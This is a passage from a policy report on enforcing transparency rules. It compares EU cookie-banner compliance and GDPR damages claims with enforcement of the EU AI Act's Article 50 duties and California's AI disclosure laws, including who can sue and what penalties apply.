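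Other French sites changed too. Dimova and colleagues found 16% more compliant sites by March 2022 and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published recommendations in 2020, or after its grace period for following them ended in March 2021. This is the best evidence that fining two famous companies can frighten others into complying, but it comes from only 81 French sites.

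The comparison between countries is less flattering to fines.

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Sites in sample | Cookie cases | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 66 | 15 | None recorded |
| Austria | 44.4% | 99 | 19 | None recorded |
| Spain | 43.2% | 148 | 74 | €37.0 million |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | 124 | None recorded | None recorded |
| France | 42.0% | 81 | 43 | €645.3 million |
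| Netherlands | 25.8% | 93 | 14 | €1.2 million |
| Poland | 20.2% | 163 | 2 | €40,000 |
| Bulgaria | 14.1% | 85 | None recorded | None recorded |

Denmark has the highest compliance without a recorded fine, and Slovakia slightly outperforms France without a recorded case. Across 23 countries, compliance correlated moderately with the number of cases (0.42) and more strongly with whether the authority had published guidance on cookie banners (0.62). These correlations don't establish causation, because a country whose public cares about privacy may have both an active regulator and more careful website owners. Fines can also affect compliance in other countries, which makes the comparison less clear. For example, a Slovak site can copy a banner that Google redesigned because of a French fine. The largest EU-wide increase in compliance came in 2024, and Dimova and colleagues could not attribute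 it to any single fine.

noyb tried a cheaper method in May 2021. It wrote to the owners of 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a major supplier, pointed out the violations and threatened formal complaints. By August, 42% had fixed the problems. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, after a second round of letters, though the French fines fell in the same period and probably contributed. The letters worked much like a cure period, and they did not cost a regulator any time.

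Regulators have paid less attention to the companies that supply cookie banners. Three of them provide about 62% of supplier-made banners, so changes to their default settings could reach thousands of sites. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot banners had a reject option, compared with 49% for OneTrust, 13% for the open-source tool Cookies Consent and 27% for banners that sites built themselves. Dimova and colleagues concluded that website owners made most of the improvements and that the suppliers hardly responded to enforcement.

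A reject button may also be hard to find, or do nothing. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) describes sites that put the button in a corner. Studies reviewed in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found that many sites set tracking cookies before visitors choose, or keep collecting data after they refuse. Software can also detect this tracking, but ordinary visitors cannot see it. Site owners who want to look compliant without losing advertising revenue will be tempted to change the button and keep the tracking.

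Even so, compliance rose much more than it did under the ADA. Dimova and colleagues found only 287 cookie cases in a database of European decisions, compared with thousands of US web accessibility suits a year. Yet the share of cookie banners with a reject option grew by 28 percentage points, while the failure rate in WebAIM's scans of home pages barely moved. Difficulty probably explains much of the difference, since adding a button is a single repair that most banner software already supports, and an accessible site needs constant upkeep. But more than two-thirds of the banners still had no reject option six years after the GDPR took effect.

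### Claims for damages

People who do not want to wait for a regulator can sue for compensation. The GDPR does not provide statutory damages, so the amount depends on the harm they can prove. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a violation alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm need not be serious. DLA Piper reports that in September 2025 the Court accepted fear or annoyance as harm if claimants prove that they have these feelings and that the violation caused them. Ireland's Supreme Court said the same year that awards for distress alone would be "very, very modest". Such awards rarely cover the cost of suing, so a person irritated by a missing reject button has little reason to go to court.

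In January 2022, a regional court in Munich awarded €100 to a visitor whose IP address a website had passed to Google. The site loaded typefaces from Google Fonts, a free library on Google's servers, each time someone opened the page. Many German sites did the same. Anyone could detect this from the page's code, and owners could stop it by storing the font files on their own servers. The award prompted large numbers of letters to German website owners during 2022 demanding money over the fonts, often €170. Like the American firms that sue over accessibility, the senders could find targets with software and ask for less than it would cost to fight.

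The wave subsided after criminal investigators stepped in. In December 2022 Berlin prosecutors announced searches targeting a lawyer and his client, whom they suspected of attempted fraud and extortion in at least 2,418 cases. They believed the men had used software to find the sites and simulate visits, so nobody had suffered the distress the letters described. About 2,000 recipients had already paid. In March 2023 the Munich court rejected a similar claim as an abuse of rights, reasoning that a person who seeks out violations to collect money has not been harmed by them.

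The weak point in this business was that claimants had to prove harm. Under Washington State's email law, recipients can collect a fixed sum even if they never read the message, so a plaintiff there would not have had to invent any distress. Germany's experience also shows that a mass campaign can start without statutory damages if one court award suggests an amount to demand and the violation is common and easy to find.

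Competitors can sue without proving distress. In October 2024 the Court of Justice allowed a German pharmacist to rely on the GDPR in an unfair competition suit against a rival who sold medicines on Amazon without getting customers' explicit consent to use their health data. Competitors have their own reasons to watch for violations, and they usually want a court order rather than compensation. They may also sue over trivial breaches to raise a rival's costs, the kind of enforcement that Landes and Posner feared.

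In April 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that national law may let consumer groups sue over GDPR violations without a mandate from any particular person. The federation of German consumer organizations, which won that ruling against Meta, had already obtained one of the most important decisions on cookies. In its suit against Planet49, the organizer of an online lottery, the Court ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent. Going around the regulators did not make the case any faster. The lottery took place in 2013, and Germany's highest civil court did not finish with the case until May 2020.

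## Who enforces the EU AI Act's transparency duties, and how?

The EU AI Act assigns enforcement mainly by who built the technology. When a company sells a chatbot or image generator that runs on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office in Brussels enforces the transparency rules against it. National authorities handle most other companies, including nearly all of those that only use AI. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the location of a company's headquarters decides which regulator leads a case, so many of the hardest cases go to Dublin. The transparency rules, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have applied since August 2, 2026, but that spring the European Commission listed contact points for fewer than a third of EU countries. People who come across an unlabeled deepfake can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

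### Five duties

Providers have two duties under Article 50, and deployers have three.

| Duty | Who | Example | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Provider | A support chatbot introduces itself as an AI | It is obvious to a reasonably attentive person |
| Mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | An image generator embeds a watermark | Standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the input |
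| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorization | Deployer | A shop posts a notice that its cameras sort customers by age | Lawful use to detect crime |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | An advertiser discloses that an actor's voice is synthetic | In plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works, a discreet disclosure is enough |
| Label text on matters of public interest | Deployer | A news site says that AI wrote its election report | A person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it |

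The exception for detecting crime also applies to the other four duties, though its terms vary. Notices must be clear, reach people no later than their first contact with the system or content, and meet any applicable accessibility rules.

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Only professional users have to label deepfakes. A teenager who fakes a classmate's voice as a joke does not break Article 50, though the company that provides the voice generator must still mark the recording.

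A label would do little for the people shown in sexual deepfakes, which the Act treats more severely. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans systems meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that readily produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, and any use of AI to make such images. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

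Outsiders can check some of the five duties without the company's help. Anyone can open a shop's chatbot and see whether it identifies itself, and a regulator can generate an image and test it for a mark. The duty to label text is much harder to check because of the exception for human review. Suppose a news site publishes an unlabeled, chatbot-written article about a vaccine recall. The site has complied if an editor checked the article and the site takes responsibility for it, and has broken the law if nobody checked it, but readers see the same page either way. The evidence is in the publisher's own records, just as the evidence of most GDPR violations is in the records of the company involved.

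### What the guidelines add

Article 50 uses terms that companies could read in their own favor, such as "obvious" and "standard editing". The European Commission tried to clarify them in guidelines published on July 20, 2026. Its press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing that needs no mark.

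*The EU AI Act transparency Code of Practice* (2026), an article by the translation software company Locize, describes the rules in more detail. A faithful AI translation needs no mark, but a summary or a rewrite that changes the meaning does. Public health information, political reporting and corporate reports can count as text on matters of public interest, but product descriptions and ordinary advertising do not. To use the exception for human review, a publisher must at least check the facts. The review must be the last step before publication, and readers must be able to find out who is responsible.

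These conditions make the exception easier to police. An authority that suspects a site of publishing unchecked AI text can ask who reviewed an article, when, and what they checked. A publisher that can't answer will struggle to claim the exception. The authority still needs a reason to ask, and it won't find one in the article itself.

The guidelines were late and did not yet formally apply on August 2, when companies had to start complying with the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) shows that on July 20 the Commission approved only their content. It planned to adopt them formally once they were translated into all EU languages, and they would apply only from then. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last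 updated on November 5, offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. Formal adoption had probably happened by then, but the page does not give its date.

The delay to the guidelines matters less than a delay to a law would. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding, though the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

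### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission also wanted a practical method for companies to follow. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), a group of independent experts, wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which opened for signature in June. Its two sections cover marking by providers and labeling by deployers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), providers must generally use several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text. The EU has also designed icons that deployers may use as labels.

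Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to prove compliance. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply with the marking and labeling duties, and enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that use other methods must demonstrate that those methods are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them individually.

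The EU's legislators were more cautious about the Code's legal weight, writing in a recital to the July amendment that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. An authority therefore does not have to assume that a signatory complies. A signatory challenged by an authority has a strong argument but no immunity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a binding act. The Commission can still impose common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but it has judged the Code adequate.

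Even this limited assurance is more than American website owners get from following the WCAG accessibility guidelines. A company that follows the Code can tell what the authorities will probably accept. This should help small firms most, since they are least able to pay experts to defend a method of their own.

### Who signed

The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, published on November 18, includes 266 organizations, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, including 56 that signed both.

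The providers that signed include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Their signatures could cover a large share of the AI content people see. The list, which remains open, does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, TikTok, Midjourney or the voice company ElevenLabs. Not signing does not amount to non-compliance, according to Commission guidance quoted by Locize. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 50, but they will have to justify their methods themselves.

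The signatures from deployers are less impressive. Europe has far more than 219 publishers, advertisers and political parties that might use AI-generated images or text. Fourteen of the entries are local offices of two advertising agencies, McCann and Universal Media, mostly in the Balkans. Most of the news publishers are Greek or Lithuanian. Several other signatories appear to sell advice on AI regulation, so signing is also good marketing. Lufthansa and Iberdrola signed, but neither was likely to publish a deceptive deepfake. The FTC predicted the same pattern for spam labels.

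### Which authority acts

The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive power over two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. The second consists of AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine designated by the Commission under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Office's power covers the providers of these systems, and covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

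| Possible violation | Enforcer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT produces images without a mark | AI Office, because OpenAI built both the model and the product |
| A start-up's chatbot, built on Mistral's model, does not identify itself | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside Facebook does not identify itself | AI Office, because Facebook is a very large platform |
| A newspaper publishes an unlabeled deepfake made with Google's tools | National authority |
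| A talking doll that runs on its maker's own model does not identify itself | National authority |
| An EU agency uses a deepfake without a label | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The doll is an exception because national authorities still supervise AI related to products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. They also supervise systems for running critical infrastructure and certain systems used by courts, police, border agencies and banks. The start-up and the newspaper remain under national supervision even though a large company built the model they use.

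This division leaves room for argument about who supervises specialized companies. Midjourney, for example, makes its own image model. If that model counts as general-purpose, the AI Office supervises the company. If it does not, and the product is not part of a very large platform, the national authorities are responsible. Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on how many kinds of task it can do, and a wide range is easier to show for the model behind a chatbot than for one that only produces images or voices.

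A single video can also involve two regulators. Suppose a Polish political consultancy uses an American company's video generator to fake a speech by a candidate and publishes the result without a label. If the generator did not mark the video, the AI Office can act against the American company, but only if that company also built the underlying model. The Polish authority handles the missing visible label. If the consultancy removed the mark, the AI Office may find that the generator works properly, which leaves only the Polish case. The Polish authority must still find out who made the video, and the AI Office can't take over that case.

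National authorities and the AI Office are supposed to help each other. A national authority with well-founded suspicions about a company that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, giving its reasons and the relevant facts. The Office must reply within four months, either saying that it will use its powers or explaining why not. The Act does not let the national authority overrule a refusal. An authority that sent a request on August 2 could have waited until December 2 to learn whether there would be a case.

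### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand information, order a company to preserve data or give access to an AI system, and enter business premises. It can also appoint outside experts. If it suspects a violation, it can open an investigation and notify the company. Before deciding against the company, it must send preliminary findings that explain what it thinks is wrong and what it wants done. The company can reply and can see the file, except for confidential material and internal documents. The AI Office can then order a remedy and impose a fine. It must publish the decision, including the company's name and the penalty.

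The AI Office can also close a case without finding the company guilty. The company can offer commitments, such as marking all its output by a certain date, and the AI Office can make them binding. If the company breaks a commitment, the AI Office can reopen the case or fine the company. It can also impose a daily payment of up to 5% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover to enforce a commitment, an order or a demand for information. A company with an average daily turnover of €10 million would pay up to €500,000 for each day it failed to comply.

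Very large platforms already file risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, and the European Union wants the Commission to start with those. But the Commission can use information it gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If Commission staff investigating a platform's handling of election fraud discovered that its image tool had stopped marking pictures, and the company refused consent, the AI Office would have to establish the fact again with its own powers, though that may be as easy as generating a few pictures.

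### How large the fines can be

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4%. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts under Article 50. The July amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count officially as medium-sized but are still fairly small.

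The following examples use invented companies.

| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €4 million | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Larger company | €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| Technology giant | €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

A different rule applies to larger companies. If the mid-cap in the table hired enough people to leave its category, its maximum fine would rise from €3.6 million to €15 million, even if its sales did not grow.

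These ceilings deter large providers much more than small ones. If the chance of a maximum fine is 0.1%, the expected cost is €3 million for the giant and €120 for the start-up. The giant could justify a serious marking program to avoid that, although regulators rarely impose the maximum. Fear of a fine gives the start-up little reason to spend money on compliance. The sensible way to get it to comply is to make compliance almost free, for example by having its model supplier mark the output before the start-up receives it. A chatbot notice takes only a line of text, so even €120 may be enough to persuade the start-up to add one.

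### How ready the authorities were

Each member state had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority by August 2, 2025, a year before Article 50 took effect. A country with several authorities had to choose a single point of contact. A copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* from spring 2026 listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited a final national decision. The count may understate readiness, because the Commission was still reviewing notifications and a country could have had a functioning but unlisted authority. The Commission can start legal proceedings against countries that appoint nobody.

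The countries on the list chose different kinds of bodies. Italy named its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer rights center and Lithuania its telecommunications regulator. Luxembourg proposed its data protection authority, and Spain a new AI agency. A consumer agency, which has experience with misleading advertisements, may take more interest in a shop's undisclosed chatbot than a cybersecurity agency would. Companies outside the Code could therefore face different standards in different countries.

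In an amendment to the Act, the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Its reasons included delays in setting up national authorities and missing technical standards. It did not postpone Article 50, except that providers whose generators were already on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to start marking their output. In many countries, the authorities that were not ready to supervise high-risk systems were also responsible for chatbots and deepfakes.

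Most of the best-known generators were on the market before August 2026, so they could lawfully produce unmarked images until December 2, and enforcement against them could hardly have begun earlier. The duties to identify chatbots and label deepfakes had no such delay, and national authorities could have enforced them from August. The duties that depended most on unprepared national bodies therefore took effect a few months before the one that the AI Office could check by testing a handful of products.

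The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. The amendment requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget negotiations. The Office must also enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those that cover the most dangerous capabilities. Its staff will have to divide their attention between those risks and unmarked pictures, much as FTC staff had to divide theirs between fraud and retailers' unwanted coupons.

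### What the public and competitors can do

Under Article 85, anyone with reason to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants need not have suffered an injury, so they avoid the standing problem that American accessibility testers have faced. A campaign group could use software to test a thousand chatbots and file a complaint about each one that fails to identify itself. The group noyb did something similar with cookie banners.

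The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The GDPR lets people take a regulator to court if it doesn't answer their complaint. The AI Act has no such provision, although a country's general administrative law may offer something similar. The AI Office may act on a complaint but doesn't have to, and its four-month deadline applies only to requests from national authorities. A complainant who wants an answer about a large provider may do better to persuade a national authority to take up the case, since the AI Office must explain any refusal to that authority.

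People have less financial incentive to sue under the AI Act than under any of the older laws except CAN-SPAM. The Act provides no statutory damages or right to compensation, whereas the GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm they can prove. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake may be able to sue under national laws on privacy or the use of a person's image, but the suit would usually be about the deepfake itself, and a label would not necessarily defeat it. A viewer who was merely annoyed to learn that an actor in an advertisement was synthetic has almost nothing to claim.

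Consumer organizations have a more useful tool in the EU's directive on representative actions (2020/1828), which lets approved organizations sue traders on behalf of consumers. The AI Act amended the directive to cover breaches of the Act, and this amendment has applied since July 27, 2026. An organization can ask a court to order a company to stop a violation without proving that any consumer lost money. The directive also allows claims for compensation, but for a missing label these would face the same problem as an individual's claim.

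An undisclosed chatbot would suit such a lawsuit because the defendant is a known business and the organization can record the conversation as evidence. The court order it wants is simple and would protect every later customer. The German consumer federation's cookie case shows that such lawsuits can work but can be slow.

Competitors might sue as well, especially in Germany. The Court of Justice has allowed such suits over GDPR violations, and a company could argue that a competitor gains an unfair advantage by hiding its use of AI. The argument would be easiest to make about chatbots, because a shop that discloses its chatbot may lose customers to one that passes its chatbot off as human. The Court has not yet decided whether Article 50 supports such a claim. If it does, Germany's experience with Google Fonts suggests that demand letters could follow, since software can find undisclosed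 chatbots as easily as it found the fonts. However, the senders would need a sum to demand, and the AI Act doesn't set one.

### Which GDPR problems will return

The AI Office issues its own decisions. It consults national authorities where appropriate, but they have no veto, so it avoids the disputes between them that can delay a GDPR decision. Companies also have less to gain from choosing a lenient country, because moving their European headquarters does not change who supervises a system under the AI Office's authority.

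Fines should also be easier to collect than in Ireland, where an appeal postpones payment. Companies can challenge the AI Office's decisions before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but under the EU treaties a challenge does not automatically suspend a decision. In competition cases, the Commission usually lets a company provide a bank guarantee while it appeals, so the fine may still be paid years later. But the company has to guarantee the whole sum in advance, which makes appealing to delay payment less attractive.

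Fines go into the EU's general budget, not to the AI Office. But the AI Office can charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation, including staff, so a successful case need not leave the office with less money for the next one. The office must pay for unsuccessful cases itself, which may encourage it to choose easy targets.

Enforcement will again depend on one office. If the AI Office neglects unmarked images, people across the EU will have to wait, as they did for the Irish regulator under the GDPR. The amendment sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, whereas the GDPR will have deadlines for new cases from April 2027. National authorities may also have less influence over the AI Office than they had over the Irish regulator, because they could force a dispute over Irish draft decisions but can only ask the AI Office for reasons.

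Unlike a national data protection authority, the Commission also promotes the use of AI in Europe and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest providers are based. A data protection authority is supposed to be independent of government, while the AI Office is part of the EU's executive. This could make the AI Office more willing to settle than the Irish regulator, or bolder, because it has more political weight. The commitments it accepts from companies should at least achieve more than Ireland's amicable resolutions, because the AI Office must publish them and they can bind a company's conduct toward everyone.

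For deployers, cookie banners are the better comparison. Under the AI Act, each country's authority can act against violations in its own market without waiting for a lead authority, as France's did against Google and Facebook over cookies. One slow authority therefore shouldn't block every case against deployers, but a publisher active in ten countries could face ten authorities with different ideas of what counts as human review. If a country's authority does nothing, there will be almost no enforcement against deployers there unless consumer groups or competitors go to court.

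The guidelines and the Code may accomplish more than the first fines, if published guidance helped cause the improvement in cookie banners linked to it. Adding a chatbot notice is as simple as adding a reject button, so companies that know what to do have little reason to refuse. Guidance will not deter a deployer who wants viewers to believe a fake video, and the authority in that deployer's country will have to trace the video before it can use its powers.

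## Who can sue under US state AI disclosure laws?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 50 of the EU AI Act, so who can sue depends on the state and the product. In California, only government lawyers can sue the maker of an image generator that leaves out the required machine-readable mark. But an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 if people mistake a companion chatbot, one used as a friend or partner, for a human. Neither rule had led to a prominent case by early December 2026. At least eleven states sued AI companies that year, mostly over harm to users or misleading safety claims.

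### California's laws side by side

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California is the most useful state to examine because its laws differ in who can enforce them.

| California law | Main duty | Who can sue | Cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot law, since July 2019 | Disclose a bot that would otherwise deceive a buyer or voter | State officials | The law sets no sum |
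| AI Transparency Act, since August 2026 | Machine-readable marks in images, audio and video, and a free tool to check them | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel | $5,000, with each day a new violation, plus legal fees |
| Companion chatbot law (SB 243), since January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is not human, and a protocol for users at risk of suicide | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
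| Adam's Law (SB 1119), mostly from July 2027 | Age checks, safer defaults and audits for chatbots that children use | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per violation in a June 2026 draft |

The oldest of these laws relies on state enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026). It has produced no prominent case in seven years, probably in part because it is narrow. It forbids using a bot only when the intent is to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. A shop that forgets to disclose that its support assistant is software has probably not broken it. Until about 2022, few bots could hold a conversation well enough to fool anyone for long. Customers who did feel deceived had no claim for a fixed sum that a lawyer might have taken on.

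Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that large businesses in California will have to disclose AI chatbots from 2027. This requirement could cover the shop assistant chatbots that the 2019 law mostly misses.

### A law for public lawyers only

The AI Transparency Act resembles the marking duty in the EU's Article 50, and both took effect on August 2, 2026. Legislators then rewrote the act, and the current text has been in force since September 30, according to the state legislation database of CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organization.

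A company that makes an AI generator available to the California public must put a machine-readable mark in the images, audio and video the generator produces, as far as this is technically feasible. The mark must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The company must also offer a free tool that checks a file for its marks. These requirements do not cover text.

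The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and it required companies to offer users the option of a visible label. The rewrite dropped both the size threshold and the label requirement. The legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information about a file's origin damages people's trust. Without the label requirement, a viewer in California who wants to know whether AI made a picture will often have to upload it to the right company's tool.

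Officials and members of the public can easily check whether a known company complies by generating a picture and running it through the tool. The public can only report the result, because California's Act lets only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel sue. That still leaves many possible enforcers, since the state has 58 counties and nearly 500 cities. A winning office recovers its legal fees, which makes a case more affordable for a small city. A county can sue even if the attorney general shows no interest, whereas under the EU's AI Act only the AI Office can pursue the providers it supervises.

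California's penalty does not depend on a company's size. If officials count violations by the day, a generator that leaves out its marks for a whole year owes $1,825,000. That is a small sum for a technology giant, which could face a fine in the billions in the EU. For a start-up with €4 million in annual sales, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €120,000, and its penalty in California would pass roughly that amount in the first month. Such small companies are now covered because the size threshold has been removed. It is unclear from the text whether a prosecutor could also count each unmarked picture as a violation, which would greatly change these figures.

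Timing explains the lack of cases well enough. The California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025) moved the Act's start from January to August 2026, and by August the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) was describing a pending rewrite. The new version also ended any earlier lawsuit over conduct that it no longer forbids. A prosecutor who had sued in August because a company offered no visible label would have lost the case on September 30, so it made sense to wait. In *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected that covering more companies might lead to more lawsuits, but it did not estimate how many.

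One provision may bring the attorney general useful tips. When a company licenses its generator to another business and learns that the business has disabled the marking, it has 72 hours to end the license or send a warning. After a warning, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, or fails to report back, the company must tell the attorney general. But Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) points out that companies do not have to monitor their licensees. A company may choose not to look for violations, and so have none to report, because it does not want to lose a customer.

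### Suing over a companion chatbot

SB 243 instead relies on private suits and provides no civil penalties, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human. Operators must also keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and publish details of it. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human.

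On paper, California's companion chatbot law could lead to a wave of lawsuits, because it combines statutory damages with fee-shifting and sets no limit on the total. A class of 50,000 users could claim $50 million for one violation each. The law also does not define a single violation. If each missed reminder counts, a teenager whose chatbot skipped one a day for 100 days could claim $100,000. The right to sue attracted attention as soon as the law passed. New York had enacted a similar law earlier, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singled out California's for its potential damages.

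Private plaintiffs have sued chatbot companies, but no prominent suit has rested on a missing notice. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California court over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit filed the next month by a man who said the chatbot had encouraged him to attempt suicide. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI in a single week of October. Some of these suits may cite SB 243 among other claims, but the main harm behind them is injury or death.

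SB 243's notice rule covers fewer products than it seems to. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, which are the ones people are most likely to mistake for an employee. It covers general chatbots that can act as companions, but it requires notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, and most ChatGPT users know that it is an AI. Operators can also remove most of their risk by adding one sentence at the start of a conversation, so the likely violators are small apps that profit from users' confusion and may have little money to pay a judgment.

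Lawyers also have better cases to bring. A family that has lost a child may win millions for wrongful death, and $1,000 for a missing notice adds almost nothing to that. A claim over the notice alone would attract lawyers only as a class action. But unlike email recipients, people accept terms of service before they use a chatbot, and those terms can send disputes to private arbitration, one user at a time. The Supreme Court has generally enforced such clauses since 2011, and users bound by one cannot join a class action. Their lawyers would have to bring thousands of separate arbitrations, or take a $1,000 claim in the hope of being awarded their fees.

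It is also early to judge SB 243, which is eleven months old. Washington's email law was almost unused for 27 years until one ruling made violations common and easy to prove. A ruling that counted each missed reminder under SB 243 as a separate violation could have the same effect.

The reminder claim may not last long, though. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, and it repeals SB 243's rules for minors, including the reminders. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law requires operators to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor. Operators that admit children must assess risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits and turn off features such as persistent memory by default.

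Under California's new law, public prosecutors will be able to sue, as will a child who suffers actual harm or a parent acting for the child, according to the official summary on CalMatters (2026). Families will be able to sue only over matters such as crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful outputs, according to a press release on the California Senate's website. Only officials can act on a missing audit, and they can demand the report. In June the bill allowed penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law moves California toward the division of labor that Stephenson recommended, in which injured people sue over what they experience and officials inspect what those people cannot see.

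### What attorneys general sue over instead

States have been willing to sue AI companies, despite the lack of disclosure cases. Early in 2026, Kentucky sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the suits shared large identical passages and the same lawyers. Texas followed with a suit alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In November, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California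 AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Texas relied on its general consumer protection law, which bans deceptive business practices. Every state has such a law, so an attorney general does not have to wait for an AI statute. These laws also let a state challenge a company's conduct as a whole, while a disclosure law supports only one narrow charge. Lemos and Minzner would predict this choice of defendant. Eight states can share the work of suing one famous company, and voters will hear about it, but few would notice a suit against a little-known app that omitted a disclosure.

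Attorneys general may come to use disclosure laws as CAN-SPAM was used in the complaint against the camera company Verkada. An attorney general who is already suing a chatbot company over harm to children could add a disclosure charge to obtain its penalties, with almost no extra work. This would produce penalties under the new laws but do little to find companies that have broken only the disclosure law.

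### Is a missing notice an injury?

A private plaintiff in federal court must have standing, and the leading case on missing or faulty notices is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A class of 8,185 people sued under a federal law that provides statutory damages. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that only those people could claim damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 had the same error in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it.

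The class's second complaint is closer to an AI labeling case. TransUnion had mailed people their files in the wrong format and left a required summary of their rights out of one mailing. The Court found no evidence that anyone except Sergio Ramirez, who led the suit, had even opened the mailings, or that the format had confused anyone. The other class members therefore had no standing on this complaint, even though TransUnion had broken a rule written for their benefit.

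By the same reasoning, some users of a companion app that gives no notice would have a stronger claim to standing than others. Suppose one user pays $20 a month for six months because he believes he is writing to a woman in another city. He has lost $120 and can explain how the missing notice caused the loss. Another user knew from the start that she was talking to software. The operator owed both users the same notice, but only the first has an injury that a federal judge is likely to recognize. A tester who opens the app to check for a notice has an even weaker claim than the second user, because she was looking for the violation.

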